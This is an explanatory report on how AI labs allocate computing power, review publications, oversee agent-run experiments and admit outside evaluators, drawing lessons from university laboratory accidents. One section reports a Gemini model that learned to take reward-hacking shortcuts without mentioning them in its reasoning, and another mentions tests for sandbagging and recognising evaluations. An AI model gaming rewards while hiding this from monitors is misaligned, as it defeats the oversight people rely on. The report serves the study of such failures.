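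Most of these accounts come from people who left to start companies, and founders benefit from telling investors and recruits that large labs are slow and bureaucratic. Google says that its process balances customers' needs with long-term research. Still, Google offered Goldie more computing power to stay when she was about to leave, which suggests that the limits are somewhat negotiable. Researchers whom rivals want to hire can evidently bargain for freedom that less sought-after colleagues won't get, regardless of whether their projects are safe.

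Facebook's lab, FAIR, faced budget cuts as well as a shortage of chips. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by the four directors of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that the company, now called Meta, had announced drastic cuts to FAIR. Around the same time, Meta was reportedly offering top AI researchers packages of $100 million or more, so it still had money for research but wanted a different kind. The article makes a case for universities, but the cuts aren't in dispute.

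Yann LeCun left Meta soon afterwards to start his own company. His 2013 terms with Facebook had protected his position at NYU but did not oblige the company to keep funding the lab. In early 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* suggested that Jerry Tworek, another researcher who wanted to take more risks and had just left OpenAI, might join LeCun's start-up.

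### Tworek, Chen and the meaning of "bottom-up"

Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, and led its work on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He then wanted to work on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more staff and computing power, and that this led to a stand-off with Pachocki. He left in January 2026.

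The newspaper spoke to ten current and former employees. Several people close to the company said researchers who didn't work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to find out whether an idea worked. The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, OpenAI's video and image generators, felt neglected. In December 2025, Sam Altman had declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT after Google released a stronger model.

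Chen rejected this account, saying that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's computing power and investment, and that hundreds of bottom-up projects were exploring questions beyond any single product. Two months earlier, he had similarly told Core Memory that exploration used more computing power than training the final models did.

Chen and his critics could both be right. A project can appear on the spreadsheet but have too few chips to test its idea, so the researcher chooses the problem without controlling the resources. Management can also choose the direction of long-term research. According to notes on an April 2026 interview by Chiang, in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, Pachocki said that OpenAI reserves a very large share of its computing power for the most scalable research, even when this isn't the most efficient use at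 the time. That is a long-term investment in a direction management picked. To settle the dispute, OpenAI would need to publish how much computing power goes to projects that managers didn't select and how often they refuse requests.

Tworek attributes his departure partly to commercial pressure. The Decoder reports that he thinks risky fundamental research is no longer possible at a company where user growth takes priority. He also blames organisational structures that make it hard to work across teams, and salaries so high that researchers don't want to endanger their jobs with a bold idea. He thinks all the major labs have these problems.

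Tworek's quarrel with Pachocki seems to have been at least partly scientific. People familiar with it said that Pachocki thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising than Tworek's approach. In the April interview, Pachocki said that OpenAI was building towards continual learning, chiefly by getting models to learn from the material in front of them. So the two men may have agreed on the problem but not the method. Pachocki helps to rank OpenAI's projects, so his scientific opinion of them can affect their priority. At a university, a senior colleague who thinks a professor is on the wrong track can't usually take the laboratory away, although a grant committee can refuse the money.

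Tworek had earlier benefited from the same concentration of power. Chen told Latent Space that when OpenAI began its work on reasoning, people asked why it should try something new when its existing methods worked so well. Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever and others believed in the idea, and it took a lot of steering to get the company to support it. In a credit market, Tworek might have been able to start his continual-learning project, but he might never have scaled up reasoning enough.

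Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, had given a much warmer account of its research culture in December 2025. In *Joining OpenAI at 10*, she wrote that direction "comes from the bottom up". She described one or two researchers following an interest, a small group joining them if the results are promising, and the collaboration growing from there. Her examples include the GPT series and Sora, which researchers started as a way to understand physics and which later became an app.

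A few months later, Simo told employees that the company was looking for areas to "deprioritize" and warned them about "side quests", according to Tangermann's *Panicked OpenAI Execs Cutting Projects as Walls Close In*. The cuts included Sora, a decision that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. Simo's two messages may be compatible. Researchers may still be able to start projects, but they can't count on keeping them once those projects compete with ChatGPT for thousands of chips.

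There's much less evidence about Anthropic. Tworek praised it for focusing and executing well with less computing power and a smaller team than its rivals. That hints at firm central direction, but he was judging a competitor from outside and didn't describe how its researchers obtain chips.

None of these refusals seems to have had much to do with safety. Dai and Tworek went without the chips they wanted because managers preferred other research. The same procedure could stop a dangerous experiment, but it could also leave a safety project short of chips if it does nothing for the next model. Chen groups alignment, the work of getting models to do what people intend, with post-training, which prepares models for use. Alignment researchers at OpenAI therefore have a recognised place in the research plan, but they may have to compete with colleagues whose work leads more directly to a product.

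### When AI agents run the experiments

Working hours used to limit how many experiments a researcher could run, even one with plenty of chips. AI agents are removing that limit because they can write code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday across the company's whole research organisation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this ratio as research output, but it measures how long the agents run, and an agent can run for hours without achieving much.

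Researchers vary widely in how much they use the agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day, at the prices customers pay, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company had also acquired much more computing power in that time, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

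People still choose the projects. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to study to communicating the results, and found that high-level planning made up a tiny part of that work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says people also decide which results to pursue and whether to expand or pause a system.

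Many research decisions happen at a lower level, though. An agent told to test an idea may select the data, write the code and start other agents to help. A researcher supervising four or more agents at once can't follow every step. Researchers who work this way have more autonomy than before, because they need fewer colleagues to pursue an idea, but they know less about what is happening in their experiments.

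Agents also make reviewers' work harder. Suppose they enable each of the 200 researchers in the invented lab to run ten experiments a month, up from two. Reviewers then have 2,000 experiments a month to oversee instead of 400. Because the lab still has 1,000 accelerators, the average experiment uses a fifth as much computing as before and is more likely to fall below a threshold for review.

Agents may also reduce the informal oversight that researchers get from one another. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels have also declined. Asking an agent instead is a sensible way to save time, but a colleague helping to fix a broken experiment might also have noticed that it had access to something it shouldn't.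 OpenAI doesn't connect any incident with this change.

Chips are still scarce, so the people who allocate them have considerable control over agents as well as researchers. But OpenAI's own figures show a weakness in controlling research one model at a time. In the week after it restricted Astra in August, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These numbers imply that Astra-class models had accounted for roughly a quarter of this computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

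Researchers had mostly found other uses for the chips. That may have been a good outcome, since the other models didn't raise the same concern. But a reviewer who watched only Astra would have missed where the work went, and a policymaker who expected the restriction to slow OpenAI's research overall would probably have been disappointed.

OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. Pachocki says it would differ from the "research intern" OpenAI already has in how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions must be. If OpenAI succeeds, a manager with a flexible pool of chips could give some to an agent without knowing which experiments it will choose to run. The manager would be approving a budget, and someone else would have to check the experiments.

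## Who decides what may be published

A researcher who has finished an experiment still needs permission to share the results outside the company. Publication review is the company's procedure for approving papers, posts and code before release. Companies use it to keep their methods from competitors, protect their reputation, and keep dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it.

Whether withholding research helps or harms safety depends on the reason. If a company hides a result to stay ahead of competitors or avoid embarrassment, outsiders can't criticise it. But when a company withholds instructions that would help someone build a weapon, publication review is itself a safety process, because someone other than the author judges whether the work could do harm and can block its publication. A researcher with an unlimited right to publish could ignore that judgement, but publication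 freedom prevents only interference for business reasons.

### From draft to approval

Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) gives the most detailed public account of one company's procedure, based on internal webpages, correspondence and interviews. Google already had a standard review that checked its researchers' papers for trade secrets and other problems. According to three employees, the company added another round of review for "sensitive topics" in June 2020.

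Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing any of dozens of topics, including face analysis, the oil industry, China, Covid-19, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. The consultation could therefore affect which problems they chose to study as well as what they published.

Managers sometimes intervened when a paper was nearly ready. Authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails over one paper. The grounds for objecting were broad, since Google warned on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. That wording doesn't distinguish harm to the public from harm to the company.

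An author who disagrees with the company's reviewers can revise the paper, argue with them or look for a sympathetic senior manager. Reuters describes no independent body that hears appeals. When a journal rejects a paper, a scientist can send it to another journal, but an employee whose company blocks a paper would have to resign before submitting it elsewhere, and even then might not be free to use the results.

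### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI acted on its Charter's warning that it would publish less for safety reasons. It published a paper on GPT-2 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and the training data. Its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), explained that people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk.

OpenAI immediately released a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave some outside researchers access to study how people might misuse the model and how to detect its output. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

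Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, perhaps for publicity. The absence of misuse doesn't show whether they were right, because the model may have been harmless or the delay may have given people time to prepare. The case does show that secrecy can fail to delay others for long, since by August two graduate students had built and released their own copy of the full-sized model.

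Still, OpenAI named a specific danger, withheld only part of the work, let outsiders examine it, and lifted the restriction when the danger did not appear. Later restrictions have rarely had all four of these features.

### Google's sensitive topics and Timnit Gebru

Google's 2020 review was mainly about reputation, judging by the changes it produced. Reuters found that a senior manager had told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, the software that picks videos for YouTube users. The manager added that this didn't mean hiding the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation, but the published version described how such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The researchers also removed every reference to Google's products.

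Researchers softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes in another paper after company reviewers asked them to, according to one source. The paper that took 100 emails described a more obvious hazard: a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After the reviews, the researchers removed a discussion of how this might break copyright and privacy law, and Google published the rest. The review reduced Google's legal exposure but left the security finding in, which was probably good for the public. It also suggests that the reviewers weren't mainly worried about misuse.

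Timnit Gebru, who led a 12-person AI ethics team at Google with Margaret Mitchell, lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Google ordered her not to publish it. In an email to staff, Jeff Dean, who then oversaw Google's AI research, wrote that Gebru had demanded the names of everyone consulted about the paper and their exact comments as a condition of staying. Google says it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says she was fired.

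According to Reuters, Dean objected that the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. An ordinary referee might have made the same complaint, but referees don't usually work for the company whose technology the paper criticises, and the author can read and answer their comments. Reuters couldn't establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review, so the case is better evidence about the lack of an appeal than about that policy.

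The paper appeared the following March anyway. Gebru had written it with academics over whom Google had no authority, including Emily Bender of the University of Washington. Working with outsiders, one of the four parts of autonomy, can protect a paper from a company veto.

Dean also pointed out that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI development in the previous year. But four Google researchers, including Mitchell, believed the company was starting to interfere with crucial studies of possible harms. The number of papers doesn't refute their complaint, because a company can publish hundreds of papers on safety and still suppress the few that would embarrass it.

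### Secrecy since GPT-4

In March 2023, OpenAI withheld more about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-2. It left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. OpenAI did publish a long account of the model's risks and the tests it had run.

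Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules next. In a Financial Times investigation summarised in *The Next Web*'s *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's lead. Certain papers had to wait six months and researchers needed several approvals, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely.

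A scientist who must wait six months to publish will lose much of the recognition to a competitor who publishes in the fourth month. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, whose start-up Iris.ai builds an AI system for science, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind now releasing something as important as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, so readily.

DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that it did not block papers on security flaws, but gave other companies time to fix a flaw before publishing. Allowing time for fixes is normal in computer security, but it can't justify suppressing an unflattering comparison between models.

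In October 2025, The Information reported that papers from Meta's FAIR lab now needed an extra review before publication, and that Yann LeCun had talked of stepping down as chief scientist because of it. He left soon afterwards, though he was also founding a start-up. That July, Mark Zuckerberg had written that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Meta's concern may have been sincere, but putting all of a lab's papers through extra review is a much broader measure than withholding a dangerous model.

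WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's negative economic effects, such as job losses. When the economist Tom Cunningham left the company, he told colleagues that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later argued in an internal message that a company responsible for putting AI into the world should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. OpenAI maintained that the team's work was rigorous. Misuse isn't a plausible reason to withhold an unemployment forecast, since nobody could use one to build a weapon.

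Complaints continued in 2026. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) describes frustration among DeepMind employees in London over legally binding limits on what they may say.

### When secrecy is a safety measure

The strongest case for reviewing papers before publication is that nobody can take them back. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't make readers forget a published method for removing a model's safeguards. Authors are also poor judges of the danger, because they want credit for the work and because a machine learning expert may not recognise which detail of an experiment would help someone make a pathogen.

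Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, take a more favourable view of openness. They accept that publishing some attacks, such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model will read), may not promote safety. But they think public research on weaknesses is more likely to end well than "security through obscurity", because other developers may have the same weakness and can't fix it if they don't know about it. This argument works best for flaws that somebody can repair, and is much weaker for information about biological weapons, where there may be no quick repair.

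Companies can cite danger when their real concern is competition. What they withhold, from whom and for how long can help reveal the motive. If the danger is real, the company can usually cut the hazardous details and publish the rest, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It can also show the full work to a few trusted outside experts. A company that won't let even those experts see a poor test result is probably protecting its reputation.

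The length of a delay can also suggest the reason for it. Six months gives a company a useful head start over a competitor but doesn't make a recipe for a weapon any less dangerous. A fixed embargo makes sense as a safety measure mainly when the company will use the time to fix something.

Some information is both commercially sensitive and relevant to safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information private: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". But training details can also help an expert judge a model's risks. Reviewers could at least tell authors in writing which reason applies, and leave the judgement about misuse to people who aren't responsible for the product.

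### How much the companies publish

Nobody outside a company can count the papers it has blocked. The available measurements count what came out instead.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They used an AI model to help identify papers on safety and reliability, and reported 1,178 such papers among 9,439. The total seems to count the safety papers twice. If so, the correct total is 8,261, of which about 14% are safety papers.

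Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit for a paper according to its share of the authors. By that measure, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. A smaller share of the companies' papers dealt with what happens once people are using a model. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, and found them in about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

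Across the whole sample, the universities published about two and a half times as many papers as the companies, but the gap was wider on some topics. On misinformation, the universities published 53 papers and the companies 8. The companies nearly matched them on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, with 24 papers to 28. Companies have a commercial reason to study accuracy, because customers don't want a model that makes things up.

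These figures are consistent with suppression, but a company would get the same numbers if its researchers had never studied misinformation. The search also missed relevant papers that used other words. And Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports companies publish about the risks of particular models, where much of the companies' safety work now appears.

The number of papers also fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues suggest deliberate secrecy and DeepMind's move towards products as possible reasons. The decline came before the press reported the six-month embargo, so either the restrictions already applied informally or researchers had less time for papers. Other institutions also published less, which suggests that DeepMind's policies weren't the only cause.

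Releasing code is a stricter test of openness than publishing papers, because other scientists often need the code to check a result. Besiroglu and colleagues drew a random sample of 565 papers from the Neural Information Processing Systems conference and found 94 that introduced a new machine learning model. Of these, 69 (73%) had public code. In a regression that adjusted for the year and the number of authors, the estimated rate was about 81% for purely academic teams and 49% for purely industrial ones.

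That estimate is rough because it is based on only 94 papers. The data also stop in 2021, when code-sharing was increasing and before ChatGPT and the tighter rules that followed. The comparison probably understates how closed companies are, because every company paper in it had already passed the company's own review.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed the questions and added new companies, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. The lack of information about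 use and effects matches what Strauss and colleagues found in the papers.

### What Google admitted in October 2026

Google has the best-known embargo, but it has also published one of the more useful recent accounts of a training mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which Google meant to penalise a model for earning rewards without doing the task properly. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning the model wrote before answering as well.

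Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had become harder to monitor, though anyone reading only its reasoning would have thought the training was working. Google uses this result to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Google had reputational and competitive reasons not to publish the account, which discloses an error that rivals can now learn from without making it themselves. But Google chose the example, and the lesson supports a policy it already had. Publishing a result that counted against its current safeguards would be a tougher test of its openness.

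Google's reporting on its models has also improved. In 2025 it published a six-page model card, a short summary of a model's abilities, limits and test results, three weeks after making Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes a letter of complaint about the delay, the lack of substantive detail on external evaluations, and Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies had taken part in testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to well over 30 pages and has sections on independent external testing and on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed in them.

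Google was more cautious with the model itself, at first limiting Argon to selected users (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A company can therefore keep a dangerous model from the public and still publish what it knows about the danger.

### Which outside checks need publication

Other scientists can't repeat the experiment on Google's penalty unless the training method is published, and they can't correct a mistake in a paper that never appears. The British lawmakers also depended on publication, because they could not have learned from a confidential test by a government laboratory whether Google had kept a promise made at an international summit. Anyone comparing companies also needs published results, since they can't compare private reports sent to different evaluators.

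Other checks work well in private. An external evaluator can test whether a model helps with biological weapons without publishing the questions, and it would be reckless to publish the model's answers. Investigating an incident requires logs and conversations with staff, most of which will never appear in a paper. An internal research model may have no public documentation, so confidential access may be the only way for an outsider to examine it.

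Strauss and colleagues propose giving different groups different access to information about how people use released models. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel disclosure. They compare this to banking, where the law requires banks to report suspicious transactions to the authorities in confidence and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Companies would have less reason to fear that every disclosure will lead to a lawsuit, a fear that Strauss and colleagues think partly explains the present secrecy.

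Frontier developers began to offer deeper confidential access in autumn 2026. Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Both can be true, but a report with its important findings redacted might not be much better than no report.

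The terms were in dispute until shortly before the announcement. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". In private, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Under one proposal, lab employees would watch the evaluators at work, which would protect secrets but might discourage staff from talking candidly to the evaluators.

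Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may say publicly when it has made large cuts.

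OpenAI's rule gives readers some protection because they know that something is missing, but they can't tell whether the company cut a trade secret, a dangerous detail or an embarrassing result. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can also be evidence needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. A second evaluator with access to the full text could check the cuts, provided the company hadn't chosen that evaluator too.

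## How autonomy weakened safety rules in universities and machine learning research

AI companies took much of their research culture from universities, where safety staff have tried for decades to enforce rules on independent scientists. Laboratories that handle explosives, pathogens and radioactive material offer better evidence of how safety rules fail than computer science does. In several of the best-documented cases, somebody had already noticed a problem, but nobody with the power to fix it did.

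### Who controls a university laboratory

A principal investigator is the scientist who runs a university laboratory and is responsible for its work. Principal investigators win the grants, choose the research and have great influence over the careers of their students and junior researchers. The university employs principal investigators and can be taken to court if somebody dies in their laboratories, but it doesn't direct their experiments.

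*Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013) describes an October 2008 inspection of Patrick Harran's chemistry laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Safety staff sent Harran a list of 31 findings, including that people weren't wearing lab coats. According to *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022), the staff didn't follow up to make sure he had dealt with the findings. Two months later, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant, was transferring a chemical that ignites in air when her syringe came apart. She wasn't wearing a lab coat, her sweater caught fire, and she died of her burns.

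California's workplace safety regulator found that Sangji had never received adequate training, and that UCLA's own safety officials considered missing protective equipment "part of the culture". Prosecutors charged both Harran and the university's governing body. The university accepted stricter rules and unannounced inspections. Harran agreed to a $10,000 fine and 800 hours of community service in return for having the charges against him eventually dismissed. But some of the hazards weren't entirely under his control. His laboratory was in cramped temporary rooms because the university hadn't finished the permanent ones.

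Sangji's death was one of the accidents that led to *Safe Science* (2014), a National Research Council report on academic chemistry. Its committee of chemists, safety managers and behavioural scientists heard from researchers, visited laboratories and examined how other industries handle safety. The committee found that some principal investigators regard inspections and safety procedures as an obstacle to research and a violation of their academic freedom. Students and postdocs may hesitate to raise concerns because they depend on their principal investigator for money, training and their next job. These findings were expert judgement, and the committee didn't measure how often people stay silent.

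Several of its recommendations would change principal investigators' incentives to be careful. Universities should consider safety when deciding promotions, tenure and pay. They should also buy protective equipment centrally, since a scientist who pays for it out of a grant has less left for research. Researchers should write a hazard analysis in their notebooks before each experiment, and they should be able to report near misses anonymously and without punishment.

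### The explosion at Texas Tech

An explosion at Texas Tech University in January 2010 led to the first investigation of an academic laboratory by the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that can recommend changes but not enforce them. For its report, *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the board interviewed the people involved and examined records. It looked for failures at every level, from the laboratory bench to the funding agency, on the theory that accidents usually happen only when several defences fail together.

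The laboratory made potentially explosive compounds for a research programme on detecting them. Its two principal investigators had set a limit of 100 milligrams per batch, but they had told only some of the students, and nobody had written it down. None of the students interviewed knew of a strict limit. A fifth-year graduate student and a first-year student he was mentoring needed enough of one compound for a series of tests and worried that separate batches would differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once, 100 times the limit. No rule in the laboratory, department or university required them to ask first. The fifth-year student took off his goggles, then came back to stir the powder "one more time", and it detonated. He lost three fingers and injured an eye.

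The students had a respectable scientific reason for making a bigger batch. An AI researcher who gives a model one more tool to make a test realistic could reason similarly, and might also see no need to ask anyone.

About three years earlier, another student in the same research groups had confused two units and made 30 grams of an explosive. A principal investigator found out at a group meeting and immediately divided the explosive into safer quantities, but nobody reported the mistake outside the groups. The student who later lost his fingers had witnessed the exchange. The incident didn't lead to a written rule, which might have stopped him.

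Safety inspectors at Texas Tech frequently found violations in the chemistry department's 118 laboratories and told the principal investigator and the head of department, but often nobody fixed them. The inspectors couldn't close a laboratory, and their office reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no authority over research. The head of department also ran a laboratory, which created a potential conflict of interest. Some principal investigators thought inspectors who reported violations were "building a case" against them, and some said they couldn't "babysit" their students.

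The funding agreements required advance approval for research on people, animals and recombinant DNA, but not for making explosives. The Department of Homeland Security, which paid for the work, made the university responsible for researchers' safety and set no specific conditions of its own.

After the explosion, the funder and the universities tightened controls using authority they already had, without needing a new law. Every university in the programme stopped work on such materials, for about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere. The department demanded written procedures and review by outside experts. Texas Tech moved its safety office under the vice president for research, who controls internal research money.

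### Inspectors who rank below the scientists

Huising and Silbey studied a university that was trying much harder to make its laboratories follow safety rules. From 2001 to 2007, they observed meetings, interviewed staff and collected documents at an American research university they call Eastern. Government inspectors had recorded more than 3,000 violations of environmental law there. Nearly all were minor, but the inspectors couldn't work out who was responsible for what. Eastern agreed to build a new safety system, with coordinators in its departments to inspect laboratories and help researchers follow the rules. Its leaders believed in the project and funded it generously, so a lack of support from them can't explain the difficulties that followed.

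The hardest problem was deciding what to do about a professor who ignored the rules. A facilities coordinator described, half joking, what would happen to a complaint. A safety representative raises it with the professor, who replies "don't bother me". The representative tells the department's coordinator, and the professor gives them both the same answer. The head of department then speaks to the professor, also without success. The complaint then goes to the department's safety committee, which includes other professors who also don't want to be bothered.

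Eastern had the formal power to close a laboratory, suspend its funds or dismiss someone for a very serious incident, but the head of radiation protection could remember only three cases in more than 25 years that had reached that level. In one, the university's president recommended dismissing a scientist who had deliberately broken the rules.

The first step for minor incidents was a conversation, and nobody recorded the problem unless it came up in an official inspection. One member of the planning committee pointed out that a person could get oral warnings from five people for the same fault without anyone realising. Researchers preferred this arrangement because they feared that the system would add up small lapses until they looked like a serious offence. But adding up small lapses is much of the point of monitoring, and a company that lets researchers settle every alert informally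 will also miss repeated faults.

Laboratories at Eastern did become safer, mostly through persuasion. In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey describe a coordinator asking how much of a corridor had to be clear. City rules required main corridors to be free of obstruction, but Eastern's were full of freezers, bicycles and centrifuges. The university's safety specialist wouldn't give a number, because he judged each corridor separately. The coordinators had to avoid looking ignorant in front of scientists, so they met every week, compared cases and worked out advice that was practical and close enough to the rules. Huising's *Producing Professional Authority through Scut Work* adds that laboratory safety professionals gain authority over scientists by keeping the menial parts of their job. It is harder to dismiss somebody who regularly turns up to do useful chores than somebody who only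 sends reports.

Persuasion worked less well on the most powerful scientists. Basbug and colleagues analysed 5,057 violations in 236 laboratories at one university between 2006 and 2010, and drew on 105 interviews with safety staff. The same team inspected each laboratory throughout, using the same form, so a change of inspector can't explain the differences. Laboratories averaged 6.6 violations each per year.

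Better-funded laboratories had more violations, even after adjustment for publications, number of staff, department and the principal investigator's background. Across the whole sample the effect was small, at about half an extra violation a year for each doubling of funding. But when a laboratory moved from below the median for funding into the top 5%, it had 5.6 more violations a year than before.

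Basbug and colleagues also argue that tenured professors break more rules, but that difference disappeared once they took funding into account. Their data better support a link between violations and funding than one between violations and tenure. But the link with funding may exist because richer laboratories do more hazardous work, which counts of papers and people measure poorly. A violation could also be as minor as an untidy bench.

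The interviews suggest how powerful scientists avoid safety rules. Some didn't see the findings as safety issues, some argued with the inspectors, and others left the repairs to a student or laboratory manager and took no further interest. One coordinator described a series of three letters, the last threatening to close the laboratory and inform its federal funders. The third letter always got a response, although the university's records showed that it had closed laboratories only for fraud or financial misconduct, never for safety violations. The power to stop work can evidently be effective even if it is rarely used, as long as scientists believe it could be.

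### Why nobody can compare the accident rates

Nobody has the data to compare accidents in laboratories that give scientists more freedom with accidents in those that give them less, which would be the obvious test of whether autonomy is dangerous. *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) found no comprehensive record of academic laboratory accidents. The Chemical Safety Board had counted 120 since 2001, with 96 serious injuries and three deaths, but universities had to report only the severe ones. Calculating an accident rate also requires the number of people at work and the hours they spent on hazardous tasks. The best study across several institutions covered 574 accidents in Colorado between 1966 and 1984, but 81% of those happened in teaching laboratories, where students have very little autonomy.

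Many accidents also go unreported, though it isn't clear how many. Ménard and Trant report that in several studies, 25% to 38% of laboratory staff had been in an accident or injury that they hadn't reported to their supervisor. *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, applies the same percentages only to people who had been in an accident. If 40 out of 100 staff had been in an accident, 25 to 38 of them would have failed to report one by the first account, but only 10 to 15 by the second.

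Comparisons of safety practices in universities and industry rely mainly on self-reports. In one survey that Ménard and Trant review, 18% of academic researchers said they assessed risks before an experiment, compared with 43% in industry and 36% in government. Only 66% of academics reported wearing lab coats consistently, compared with 87% in industry. People tend to exaggerate their good habits in surveys, so the true figures could be worse in all three sectors.

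The pattern fits the idea that autonomy weakens safety, but universities differ from industry in other ways. The National Research Council notes that academic laboratories have high staff turnover and that many of their workers have little experience with the new materials they make. Such workers would have accidents under any system of management.

### How machine learning researchers reviewed themselves

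Computer scientists developed fewer safety rules because their experiments rarely hurt anyone in the room. University ethics boards mainly protect people who take part in research, and training a model on public text involves no participants in the usual sense. Potentially harmful work could therefore fall outside every category that required approval, as with the explosives at Texas Tech.

In 2020, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS) required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harm to society. Authors who foresaw no consequences could say so. The conference said it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, although it could reject one on ethical grounds. The following year, NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist on which authors indicate, among other things, whether they have discussed potential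 negative effects on society. Answering "no" isn't normally grounds for rejection.

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all of the roughly 1,900 papers at the 2020 conference. They concluded that a requirement to write these statements needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. The incentives were poor because authors didn't have to write about harm until they had finished the experiment, and they risked very little by doing it badly. The checklist takes authors less effort, but it reveals even less about how carefully they have thought.

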